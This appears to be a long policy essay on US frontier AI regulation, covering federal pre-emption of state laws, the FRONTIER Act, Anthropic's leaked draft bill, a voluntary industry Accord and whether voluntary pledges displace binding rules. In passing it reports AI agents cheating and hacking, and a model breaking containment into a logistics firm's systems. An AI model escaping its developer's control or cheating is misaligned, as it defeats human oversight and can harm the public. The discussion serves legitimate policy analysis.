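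Pre-emption is implied when a court infers it from a federal law. This can happen if a company can't obey both the state and federal laws, if the state law obstructs Congress's aim, or if federal regulation leaves no room for the states in a whole field. Nuclear safety is such a field. In 1976 California stopped approving new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste. The Supreme Court let this stand in *Pacific Gas & Electric* (1983) because California's reason was economic, since plants with nowhere to send their waste could become very expensive. A state that wanted to slow AI development after Congress had taken over regulation of AI safety might try a similar argument.

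Presidents have occasionally overridden state law through agreements with foreign governments. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that required insurers to disclose policies sold in Europe around the time of the Holocaust. The law interfered with the president's agreements with European governments, under which insurers were to settle claims through a voluntary commission. The Accord is also a president's voluntary alternative to compulsory disclosure, but it is a domestic arrangement with six companies, and *Garamendi* rested on the president's power over foreign affairs. If the United States and China ever agreed on rules for frontier AI, developers would have a better argument that those rules displaced a conflicting state law.

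### What presidents can do by executive order

An executive order can't repeal a state law, but it can direct federal officials to sue a state, attach conditions to federal money or use powers that Congress has already given them. President Trump tried the first two in Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order assigned a new Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also denied some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous".

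The task force still needs a legal ground for each case, and without a federal AI statute it has few good ones. A draft of the order, published in Transformer's *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*, suggested arguing that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. Under the "dormant commerce clause" doctrine, which courts infer from Congress's power over trade between states, a state may not discriminate against that trade or burden it excessively.

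The argument looks weak against transparency laws. LawAI, a legal research group, thinks a federal court is unlikely to strike down New York's RAISE Act on this ground. LawAI relies on *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, though most of the pork came from other states. California had lost an earlier pork case because a federal statute displaced the state's rule, but no such statute displaced the ban in *Ross*. LawAI accepts that a more burdensome AI law could still fail.

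In the task force's first case, Musk's xAI sued on 9 April 2026 to block Colorado's AI Act, and the Justice Department joined two weeks later. Broadband Breakfast reports that Colorado's legislature replaced the law with a weaker one in May, before any court had decided whether the original was valid. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) counts this as a win for the task force, but without a ruling, the case gives the federal government no precedent to use against California or New York.

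Other parts of the order went slowly. The Washington Legal Foundation reported in June that a delay at the Commerce Department was holding up the Federal Communications Commission, which was supposed to consider a national disclosure standard. The FTC also missed its deadline for a policy statement, and on 1 July it asked for comments on a draft suggesting that federal law implicitly overrides a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to pre-empt state law. Courts would not have to accept the FTC's view. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court gave no weight to a drug regulator's claim, made in the preamble to a rule, that federal law overrode state lawsuits.

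The funding condition doesn't repeal anything either, because a state can keep its law and go without the money. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue over the condition, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). He would have had a serious argument, since the Constitution gives Congress control of spending and a president generally can't add conditions that Congress didn't authorise.

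Trump's order of 2 June 2026 deals with the companies directly. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, explain that the National Security Agency's director decides, after classified tests of hacking ability, which models count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before a wider release. The order expressly rules out a compulsory licence or approval. It therefore places no federal duty on developers that could conflict with a state's requirements, although companies that decline to give access may find it harder to win government contracts.

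Ten days later the administration showed that it can do much more under an existing statute. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) reports that it used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice meant withdrawing the model from the public. Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, thinks this ad hoc use of powers designed for other purposes is a good reason for Congress to legislate.

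### Could California accept the Accord in place of its own rules?

A state can also accept a federal standard. SB 53 allows California's Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to the state's incident reporting rules. The document must set reporting standards at least substantially equivalent to California's and be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, but it does not have to require reports to California. A developer that declares it will follow the designated document complies with the state's reporting rules to the extent that it meets the federal standards.

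The Accord fails this test because it sets no standard for reporting incidents to any authority. A text signed by six companies and the president also probably does not count as a federal guidance document. The June order would not qualify either, because it concerns testing before release.

But the clause doesn't require the federal text to be mandatory. If the Commerce Department published guidance with a 72-hour deadline for reporting the incidents SB 53 covers, California could designate that guidance. A company that then chose to follow it but failed to do so would violate SB 53. Voluntary federal guidance could thus become enforceable through state law, but the company would still have to publish its safety framework and transparency reports under SB 53.

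SB 53 also does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. The Accord is not such a contract. But if a federal agency bought AI services on terms that forbade the developer to disclose certain incidents, those terms could limit what the developer had to report to California.

### From a three-year freeze to a federal floor

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June. It would have stopped states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still have regulated how people use AI.

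The sponsors and their critics disagreed about how many laws this would affect. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office named a California law on training data, part of another on watermarks, and the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Bullock expects courts to apply the reasoning of *National Meat* and displace any law that companies can obey only by changing how they build models. He thinks these would include Texas's ban on developing AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material, and perhaps several states' rules for chatbots that children use.

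Bullock worries most about laws that do not exist yet, because the freeze would have kept states from responding to new dangers from AI development in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when models will be more capable. In June, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). One of them, the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, said at a Washington event on 1 December that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

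The sponsors narrowed the clause when they introduced the FRONTIER Act as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July. Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, their rules for companies and people who use AI, their protections for minors and their control over what they buy. The clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The bill would override fewer laws than the June draft, but perhaps for much longer, because the summary mentions no expiry date. California could also argue in court that a law from 2025 is not "new".

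In exchange, the bill would go further than state laws do. The Commerce Department could set minimum standards for safety frameworks and license the organisations that check the largest developers. Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and fines could reach $1 million a day for each violation. States would lose the power to write their own rules in these areas but could help enforce the federal ones. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would let a state attorney general who opts in receive incident reports and sue a developer, but they would have to wait if the US attorney general is already suing over the same violation.

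Bullock considers such a trade reasonable if Congress replaces only the state rules it duplicates. He points out that xAI can satisfy SB 53 with a very basic safety framework and that Illinois has far less capacity than the federal government to supervise auditors. Industry has a different reason for wanting one standard. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told the December event that inconsistent state rules are particularly expensive for small companies. That concern is weaker for the FRONTIER Act, because few small companies train models with more than 10^26 operations. His association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that its economist expects from faster AI adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA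 Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), so the estimate depends almost entirely on that assumption.

On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that changes the clause to floor pre-emption, under which federal law overrides weaker state rules and leaves stricter ones in force. She has not released the full text. The July version would have prevented California from shortening its 15-day reporting deadline to 24 hours. The revised bill would allow that change, but if it kept the federal 72-hour deadline, that deadline would replace California's current one.

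Whole laws are harder to compare than single deadlines. A state might require reports within 24 hours but only after a death, while the federal rule allowed 72 hours and also covered incidents that hurt nobody. The state's rule would be stricter about timing but narrower in scope. Congress could avoid much of this difficulty by telling courts to compare the laws one duty at a time, and by letting a state add to a federal duty without replacing it.

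### Anthropic's leaked draft

Politico published Anthropic's draft bill, the AEGIS Act, on 16 October. The bill is based on a policy framework Anthropic released in June. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework covers developers of very large models if they have annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. They would have to test their models, publish safety plans and reports, protect whistleblowers, and tell the Commerce Department about serious incidents. Outside evaluators would review them regularly.

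The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. An evaluator that found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. To block the model, the department would have to make its own detailed case to a federal judge in Washington, DC, and no other federal agency could intervene.

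Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model running.

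Unlike Anthropic's draft, the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use before a dispute is resolved. The provisional order would take effect immediately and last up to 45 days, and the company could then challenge it. If the dispute took ten days to resolve, a harmless model could stand idle for that time under the FRONTIER Act, while a dangerous model could keep running under Anthropic's draft unless the judge granted a faster temporary order. Suspending a harmless model is expensive for the company, but letting a dangerous one run could cause irreversible harm.

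Anthropic's draft would displace state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, much as section 9(b) would. Hashim reports that it would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that getting a court order against a dangerous model would probably be harder under the draft than it is now.

Several critics compared the draft with Anthropic's own June framework, which had said that Congress should not override state law unless the federal rules met or exceeded the framework's strongest measures. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's Assembly, argued that the draft was weaker than the framework and in places weaker than existing state laws, so by Anthropic's own test it should not have overridden any of them (in Zvi, *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and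 Troubling*). The draft also gave the Commerce Department almost no power to write new rules. With the states excluded, only Congress could have tightened the standards as models improved.

Bullock was kinder, calling the draft "a pretty reasonable AI safety bill". He noted that it gave auditors better access to information than the FRONTIER Act. He also said a company might reasonably want to limit emergency powers that a hostile president could abuse. Anthropic had lost public access to Fable 5 in this way in June. He still thought the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act overall, and criticised it for not requiring auditors to have a government licence. Without that requirement, he argued, auditors would compete to offer developers the least troublesome audits.

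Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied within days. In the reply, which Zvi quotes, he said the company wanted pre-emption to be "narrow, even scalpel-like" and would revise the language. The new version would make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He argued that the power to block needs protection against abuse, but conceded that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". He said the damage thresholds came from California law, but that it was probably time to reconsider them.

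Cimino also pointed to two improvements that critics had mostly overlooked. A court could halt a company's internal use of a model as well as its release, and developers would have to report a model that broke containment and got into outside systems. That duty would cover the harmless break-in at a logistics firm, which SB 53 probably misses. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic has promised a revision, but no revised text appears to be public.

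### Would a state's waiting period survive?

Suppose California passes a law requiring developers to wait 60 days before they use a new frontier model for internal AI research. A developer in San Francisco finishes training a model on 1 March 2027, so it may not use the model to help build a successor until 30 April. The developer has signed the Accord and argues that federal policy now prefers voluntary controls.

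The argument fails because the Accord is not law. The Justice Department's task force could sue under Order 14365, but it would have to persuade a court that the wait violates the Constitution, probably by burdening interstate commerce too heavily. California would have a fairly strong case because the restricted work happens there. A similar law in a state where the developer has no staff or computers would be easier to challenge.

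The June draft would probably have blocked the wait for three years. It defined development as what a developer does with a model before deployment, which seems to cover research use before release. If the company had already released the model, California could cite an exemption for "post-deployment activities". But the wait would still restrict how the company built its next model, and a court that followed *National Meat* would probably treat that as regulating development.

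Section 9(b) of the July bill is narrower and doesn't obviously cover a wait, which is not a disclosure, an audit or an incident report. The developer could still argue for implied pre-emption. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a federal rule had deliberately let carmakers choose between airbags and other restraints, and the Supreme Court blocked a lawsuit that would in effect have required airbags. The developer could argue that Congress had likewise chosen to stop a model only in an emergency, with a written finding and a time limit. California would reply that the emergency section limits only what federal officials can do. California has the stronger argument, but the outcome is uncertain.

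Anthropic's October draft is the most likely to prevent an industry-wide wait, because it would forbid states to suspend a model's internal use on catastrophic-risk grounds. Amodei recommended such a wait six weeks after the leak. His recommendation doesn't contradict the draft, because he wants Congress to impose the wait. But if Congress had passed the draft and then failed to agree on a wait, no state could have imposed one instead.

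| Federal measure | Does California's 60-day wait survive? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The Accord | Yes | It is not federal law |
| Order 14365 | Yes, unless a court finds the wait unconstitutional | Officials can sue but can't repeal the law |
| June draft | Probably not for three years | The wait regulates how developers build models |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Probably | The wait is outside the three listed areas |
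| Anthropic's October draft | Probably not | States could not suspend internal use |
| FRONTIER Act with a federal floor | Probably | Stricter state rules stay in force |

If federal law sets only a floor, the result also depends on whether Congress adopts its own waiting period. If Congress required 75 days, that would replace California's 60, but a state that required 90 could keep its rule. The developer might argue that a longer wait is not more protective if it delays safety research. California could avoid that problem by letting the developer use the new model for safety work during the wait.

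### The bills in the old Congress and the new

None of these proposals is law, and the outgoing Congress has little time left to pass one. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December. By late November Trahan was still rewriting the bill, and no hearing on it appears to have taken place. If it hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it in the next one.

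The November elections made a full override much less likely. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. They cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. Her new version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. This comes closer to regulating pace than anything in the July bill, though a developer could disclose such work and continue it.

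A federal floor would still need Republican support. Senate rules usually require 60 votes to end debate, so Democrats would need four Republicans even if all their own senators agreed. Trump could then veto the bill, and his administration asked Congress in March for a "minimally burdensome national standard". If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House, 31 more than the Democrats have, and 67 in the Senate, 11 more than they have.

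If Congress and the president can't agree, the state laws remain in force and states can add to them. Democrats will hold 30 governorships after gaining six in November, and some Republicans want state rules too. Fiefia plans to reintroduce his Utah bill, which would require AI companies to publish safety plans and report incidents. The July version of section 9(b) would have overridden most of that bill.

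## Do voluntary statements make mandatory rules less likely?

There is little evidence so far that voluntary statements have stopped governments from making binding rules for frontier AI. Much of what developers promised in 2023 and 2024 about testing and disclosure later became law in California and New York. Their promise to stop work on a model that is too dangerous did not become law, and no American law requires developers to make such a promise. Critics suspect political displacement, in which a voluntary promise leads lawmakers to drop, delay or weaken a rule they would otherwise have made. Displacement is hard to prove or rule out because nobody can observe what lawmakers would have done without the promise.

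### Volunteering just enough

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, developed an economic theory of how voluntary action can displace legislation. Supporters of a law have to spend time and money organising, lobbying and following the details. An industry that expects such a campaign can voluntarily do enough of what the law would require that supporters no longer find the rest worth campaigning for.

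Suppose a law would be worth 100 to the public and a campaign for it would cost 30, for a net gain of 70. If companies volunteer a programme worth 70, the law would add only 30, which is what the campaign would cost, so the public has no reason to campaign. The public gets 70 either way, and the companies may save money if their programme costs them less than the law would. Displacing a law can therefore be harmless or even useful. Maxwell and colleagues identify conditions under which both sides gain, partly because nobody has to pay for a political fight.

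But if the programme delivers only 35, the public has lost 35 by accepting it. A new campaign would then make sense, since the law would add 65 at a cost of 30. That is true only if people know that the programme has failed, and they may not find out for years if the companies hold all the evidence. The Accord's signatories, for instance, have not promised to publish their auditors' findings.

Because a campaign can fail, a weaker promise is enough to deter it. If this one has a 50% chance of success, a programme worth 40 removes the motive, because half of the remaining 60 is 30, which only covers the campaign's cost. If the chance is 30%, the campaign only breaks even when the companies volunteer nothing. An industry that wants to prevent a law should therefore volunteer more as the law becomes more likely. Maxwell and colleagues found signs of this in data on toxic chemicals. Companies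 reduced their releases when membership of conservation groups grew, which the economists interpreted as a greater threat of regulation. This suggests that the threat of a law can produce voluntary action, but it doesn't show that the action prevented the law.

Governments also sponsor voluntary agreements, as the White House did with the Accord. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, argues that these agreements may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition rules out anything stronger, rather than a cheap way to avoid inefficient regulation, as some economists had thought. If so, political opposition explains both the weak agreement and the absence of a law, and the agreement has not displaced regulation.

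### When promises lead to laws

A promise can also make a law more likely. Legislators can copy wording that companies have already tried out, and companies find it hard to argue that they can't do something they already do. A promise can also give companies a reason to want the law. Suppose safety testing costs a company $5 million, and it loses another $3 million in business to a rival that doesn't test. If a law makes the rival test too, the company gets the $3 million back, so it gains from the law as long as it meant to keep testing anyway.

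Innes and Sam (2008) list two opposing motives among companies' reasons for cutting pollution voluntarily. A company may hope to discourage lobbying for tighter standards, or to bring about tighter standards that "raise rivals' costs". An outsider who sees only the cut can't tell which motive the company had.

Amodei hopes that good practices will spread even without a law, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". In his November essay, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He claims that those companies almost always become more interested in the practices after a few candidates do this.

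But Amodei has also wanted a law since at least June 2025, when he called for a federal requirement that developers disclose how they test their models and reduce the risks, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. Anthropic already published this information, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar policies, but Amodei argued that companies might have less reason to be open as their models became more powerful. In his September 2026 essay, he also called on governments to make other frontier companies match Anthropic's promise on embedded evaluators.

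### Which of the earlier promises became law?

On 30 October 2023, three months after the first White House commitments, President Biden signed an executive order that made several of them mandatory. Companies training models with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold California later adopted, had to tell the government about their training runs, their protection of model weights and their safety test results. The commitments did not necessarily lead to the order, since the administration was already drafting the order when it announced them.

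The order was also less durable than a statute. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. In 2024 Brandie Nonnecke of the University of California, Berkeley, had said that without comprehensive federal legislation the best the country could do was demand that companies keep their voluntary commitments, according to *AI companies promised the White House to self regulate one year*. The commitments outlasted the order, and the next binding rules came from the states.

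| Promise made in 2023 or 2024 | Later American rule | How the rule differs from the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Test models for dangerous abilities, partly with outsiders | Biden's order; state transparency laws | Companies must summarise their assessments, but the state laws don't require outside testers |
| Share information about risks | Biden's order; state incident reports | Fixed deadlines, but narrow definitions of an incident |
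| Protect model weights | Biden's order; state rules on safety frameworks | The company describes its protections and must follow them |
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | California's SB 942, passed in 2024 | Covers services with more than a million monthly users |
| Publish what models can and can't do | State transparency reports | Due by the time of release |
| Publish a safety framework with risk thresholds | SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 | States can penalise a company that publishes none |
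| Stop work on a model whose risks no safeguard can reduce enough | None | California can enforce such a promise only if the company's own framework includes it |
| Reward people who report flaws | None in the frontier laws | |

The disclosure promises fit the template theory well. California's stated reason for SB 53 was that voluntary safety frameworks were inconsistent. Anthropic endorsed the bill before the governor signed it, as one would expect of a company already doing most of what the bill required.

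Of the voluntary commitments, the promise to stop is the most likely to have displaced a binding rule. Companies made it in Seoul in May 2024. That September, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that would have barred developers from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York's legislators later removed a similar ban from the RAISE Act. But the reasons given at the time did not involve the Seoul promise. Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest models without considering whether people used them in risky settings, and Governor Hochul objected that New York's bill was not specific enough. Companies had also lobbied hard against SB 1047. A limit on releases would cost them much more than a disclosure rule, which is enough to explain the different outcomes for the two kinds of rule without any displacement.

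OpenAI once directly asked a state to accept other commitments in place of the state's rules. In August 2025, it urged Governor Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's requirements if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the EU's voluntary code. SB 53 has no such general exemption, only a narrow one for incident reporting.

In 2025, OpenAI proposed that any federal requirements for AI companies be entirely voluntary, according to *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025). By June 2026, it wanted Congress to write the main provisions of the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then override the states, an approach it called "reverse federalism" (Institute for Security and Technology, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). OpenAI had come to support binding rules much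 like those it already faced, but it also wanted to prevent states from adding stricter ones. Its proposal could have produced a federal law while displacing state laws.

### Did the Accord take the place of a federal law?

The Accord's signatories accept that it "may make sense" to codify its steps later. They also say, in a passage quoted by The Western Journal, that they are committed to the controls and audits regardless of "whether this is required of companies". A legislator could cite the first statement to support a law and the second to argue that there is no hurry to pass one.

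President Trump preferred to leave safety to the companies. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Hindustan Times reports that Trump called the text "almost like a constitution" and said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but didn't explain how the committee would work. According to AI Central, House Speaker Mike Johnson emphasised that the commitments were voluntary, while Senator Warren called the Accord "a recipe for disaster".

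Anthropic and OpenAI both spent September calling for federal rules, then signed the Accord, which contains none. AI Central claims that the Accord commits the companies to less than any of them had publicly demanded. That is true of these two, but not of signatories that had demanded very little, such as Musk's xAI.

It is less clear which law the Accord could have displaced. Alberto reports that Trump had rejected a slowdown two weeks before the signing, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress, and the FRONTIER Act had not had a hearing since its introduction in July, so a binding federal law was unlikely that autumn with or without the Accord. This fits Lyon's account of voluntary agreements as weak tools for governments that can't or won't do more. The companies therefore had little need to volunteer anything to stop a federal law in 2026,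 although they may have been thinking of the next Congress.

States were more likely to act, and they haven't noticeably slowed down. Illinois' governor signed SB 315 in July, the same month as the employees' letter. On 3 September, the sponsors of the three state frontier AI laws wrote in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) that reports of AI agents cheating and hacking "should serve as a warning shot to us all". New York's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit seven weeks after the Accord. A legislator withdrawing a bill and citing the Accord would be much better evidence that voluntary statements displace mandatory rules, but no such case appears to be public.

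### The November elections

Representative Trahan had made the FRONTIER Act tougher by 19 November, less than two months after the Accord. The timing alone doesn't show that the companies' promises encouraged lawmakers to ask for more, because voters had also given Democrats majorities in both chambers on 3 November. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, according to Lau and colleagues. More than two dozen House members from both parties have since formed an AI safety caucus.

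The election is the more likely cause of the change, because Trahan had less reason to make concessions to Republicans after Democrats won the House. Before any company signed the Accord, the summer's hacking incidents had also given lawmakers a reason to act.

The elections may have influenced the companies too. Anthropic's leaked draft bill from October would have stopped states from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk. On 30 November, after the Democratic victories, Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. Maxwell and colleagues' theory would predict this change, because stricter laws had become more likely. But critics had also attacked the leaked draft, and Anthropic had promised before the elections to revise it. The elections also can't have caused the training delay that Anthropic had already disclosed in its October prospectus,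 unless the company anticipated the result.

Comparing what the Accord covers with what legislators still want to require helps a little to separate these explanations. The Accord includes outside audits but no duty to report incidents to an authority. If it had satisfied legislators, they should have lost interest in audits before they lost interest in incident reporting. Trahan's revised bill would add audits of recursive self-improvement and expand incident reporting, so the promise of audits has not removed her interest in requiring them. But this is only one bill, and its sponsor wanted audits before the Accord existed.

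### What Amodei wants Congress to require

Amodei's November essay is the most detailed case by a signatory of the Accord for going beyond voluntary promises. He proposes a law based on five principles, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) both summarise:

1. Companies assess the risks when they start training a new frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as when they release it. They also report serious incidents publicly.
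2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, national security and loss of control. Regulators can block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk is unacceptable.
3. Every frontier company gives embedded evaluators access similar to an employee's.
4. A company waits 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop its successors. An agency can extend the wait, and safety work is exempt.
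5. Regulators block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match.

The first three principles would extend practices that some companies or states have already adopted, while the last two would limit the pace of development directly. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei compares his waiting period to the control rods that slow the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. The wait would give human researchers time to study a new model before it helps to build the next one. For the fifth principle, he prefers capability thresholds to a limit on computing power. He suggests no figures and would leave an expert agency to set the thresholds.

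He argues that self-regulation isn't enough because a single company that refuses to comply could endanger the public, and he wants compliance to be compulsory, as it is in aviation and medicine. Mustafa Suleyman took a similar view in *The Coming Wave* (2023), published soon after his company Inflection signed the White House commitments. He thought governments had to regulate AI but doubted that regulation would be enough to contain it.

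Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with the new law. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him about liability and about leaving states free to act. But he thinks Amodei is too confident that good management and moderate caution can make the risks of superintelligence acceptable.

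Anthropic's requests have become more demanding as earlier ones became law. In a June essay, Amodei wrote that safety advocates, including his company, had focused on measures such as transparency laws and export controls. "These are not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible," he added. By then California and New York had passed laws requiring safety frameworks and system cards, as Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes. The company asked for regular risk reports and independent evaluators as well. Its June framework included a system for rating and assigning evaluators so that companies couldn't choose the most lenient one, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

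Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that principles alone rarely make useful legislative text. This is a fair criticism of Amodei's essay, especially because Anthropic's October draft was weaker than the framework it was based on. The promised revision of that draft will be a better guide to what Anthropic wants than another essay.

### Are voluntary rules easier to adapt?

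The best argument for relying on voluntary rules is that nobody yet knows which rules will work. Karnofsky's *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024) compared companies' early safety commitments to the basic first version of a product, which its makers try out and then improve. He warned that early regulation, or even early pressure to follow voluntary standards, could be badly designed and obstruct progress. But waiting for a mature science of AI risk could take decades, so he wanted policymakers to encourage companies to develop their practices quickly and keep revising them. Londono, of the libertarian Cato Institute, called the Accord "in many ways a positive step", though he thought it left questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

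Companies can also use this flexibility to weaken their rules, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause. A law can be flexible too if the legislature sets the duty and an agency updates the details. Amodei's waiting period would work this way, since the agency could extend it without another vote in Congress.

In *AI doesn't need regulator, it needs referee*, Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, proposes a compromise between promises and rules. He wants the Commerce Department's AI standards centre to identify the industry's best safety practices and raise its standard as those practices improve. The developer of a model that met the standard for a category of risk, such as cybersecurity, would be protected from state-law liability for that risk. Companies would have a strong reason to keep up without facing a fixed rule. But people harmed by a model could lose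 their claim under state law because its developer had followed the best practice of the time, which is the kind of protection Amodei opposes.

Supporters of voluntary rules also disagree with the administration about how to run them. According to the Cato Institute's *Cato’s Londoño*, Londoño criticised the White House's separate, unpublished framework for testing AI models because it didn't make clear what the tests were meant to achieve. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a voluntary scheme is adapting well if they can't read it.

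### Do calls for regulation serve the leading companies?

As Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to obtain rules that would protect it from competitors, UA.News reports. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* similarly argues that burdensome regulation would crush new companies while established ones could afford to comply.

The economics are plausible, because a fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If compliance cost every company $20 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04% of it, while one with $500 million would spend 4%. Real costs could be much higher. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years, an average of $200 million a year, to act as an evaluator. The smaller company could not spend that much, though it would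 presumably need a far smaller contract.

AI Central applies the same reasoning to the Accord. If Congress later codified the Accord's four layers of controls, the signatories would already comply with rules they had written, while smaller developers would have to build the controls from scratch. The Accord would then be a template for law that suited the companies that drafted it.

The economist Alex Tabarrok disagrees, arguing that real regulatory capture usually happens over many years and mostly in private, whereas people are debating AI regulation in public and are largely suspicious of the industry, according to UA.News. SB 53's revenue threshold also exempts small companies from most of its duties, and Amodei wants his principles to apply only to frontier companies. A threshold doesn't remove the problem entirely, because a growing company would face the full duties just as it became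 a serious competitor.

Sacks's suspicion, like the complaints about an antitrust exemption, is more convincing for expensive standards than for delays. Amodei's proposed wait would probably hurt the leading companies most, because they are more likely to have a much more capable model. Amodei also wants to keep civil liability and stricter state laws, which does little to protect Anthropic. The October draft, which would have overridden state laws, is better evidence for Sacks's suspicion. Even if Anthropic's motives were entirely selfish, legislators would still have to ask whether a particular rule made the public safer.

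### Are the promises too weak?

Warren and many safety and consumer groups worry that companies will use weak promises to avoid strong laws. Representative Greg Casar wrote in response to Amodei's November essay, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." He and Senator Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Some AI safety experts told the outlet that Amodei's plan, though it would be mandatory, would not stop the most dangerous advances.

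Brennan and colleagues at the AI Now Institute, a critical research group, give facial recognition as a precedent. In 2019 activists wanted to ban the police from using it. Several technology companies then switched from resisting regulation to supporting milder forms of it, and Washington State passed a law, backed by Microsoft, that provided for optional audits and consultation but did not ban police use. The companies clearly promoted a weak law while campaigners wanted a strong one, but this doesn't prove that Washington would otherwise have passed a ban. King County, which includes Seattle, still banned its own agencies from using the technology in 2021. The outcome might have been different if the state had forbidden local governments to go further, and Brennan and colleagues' main fear is a weak federal AI law that forbids states to do so.

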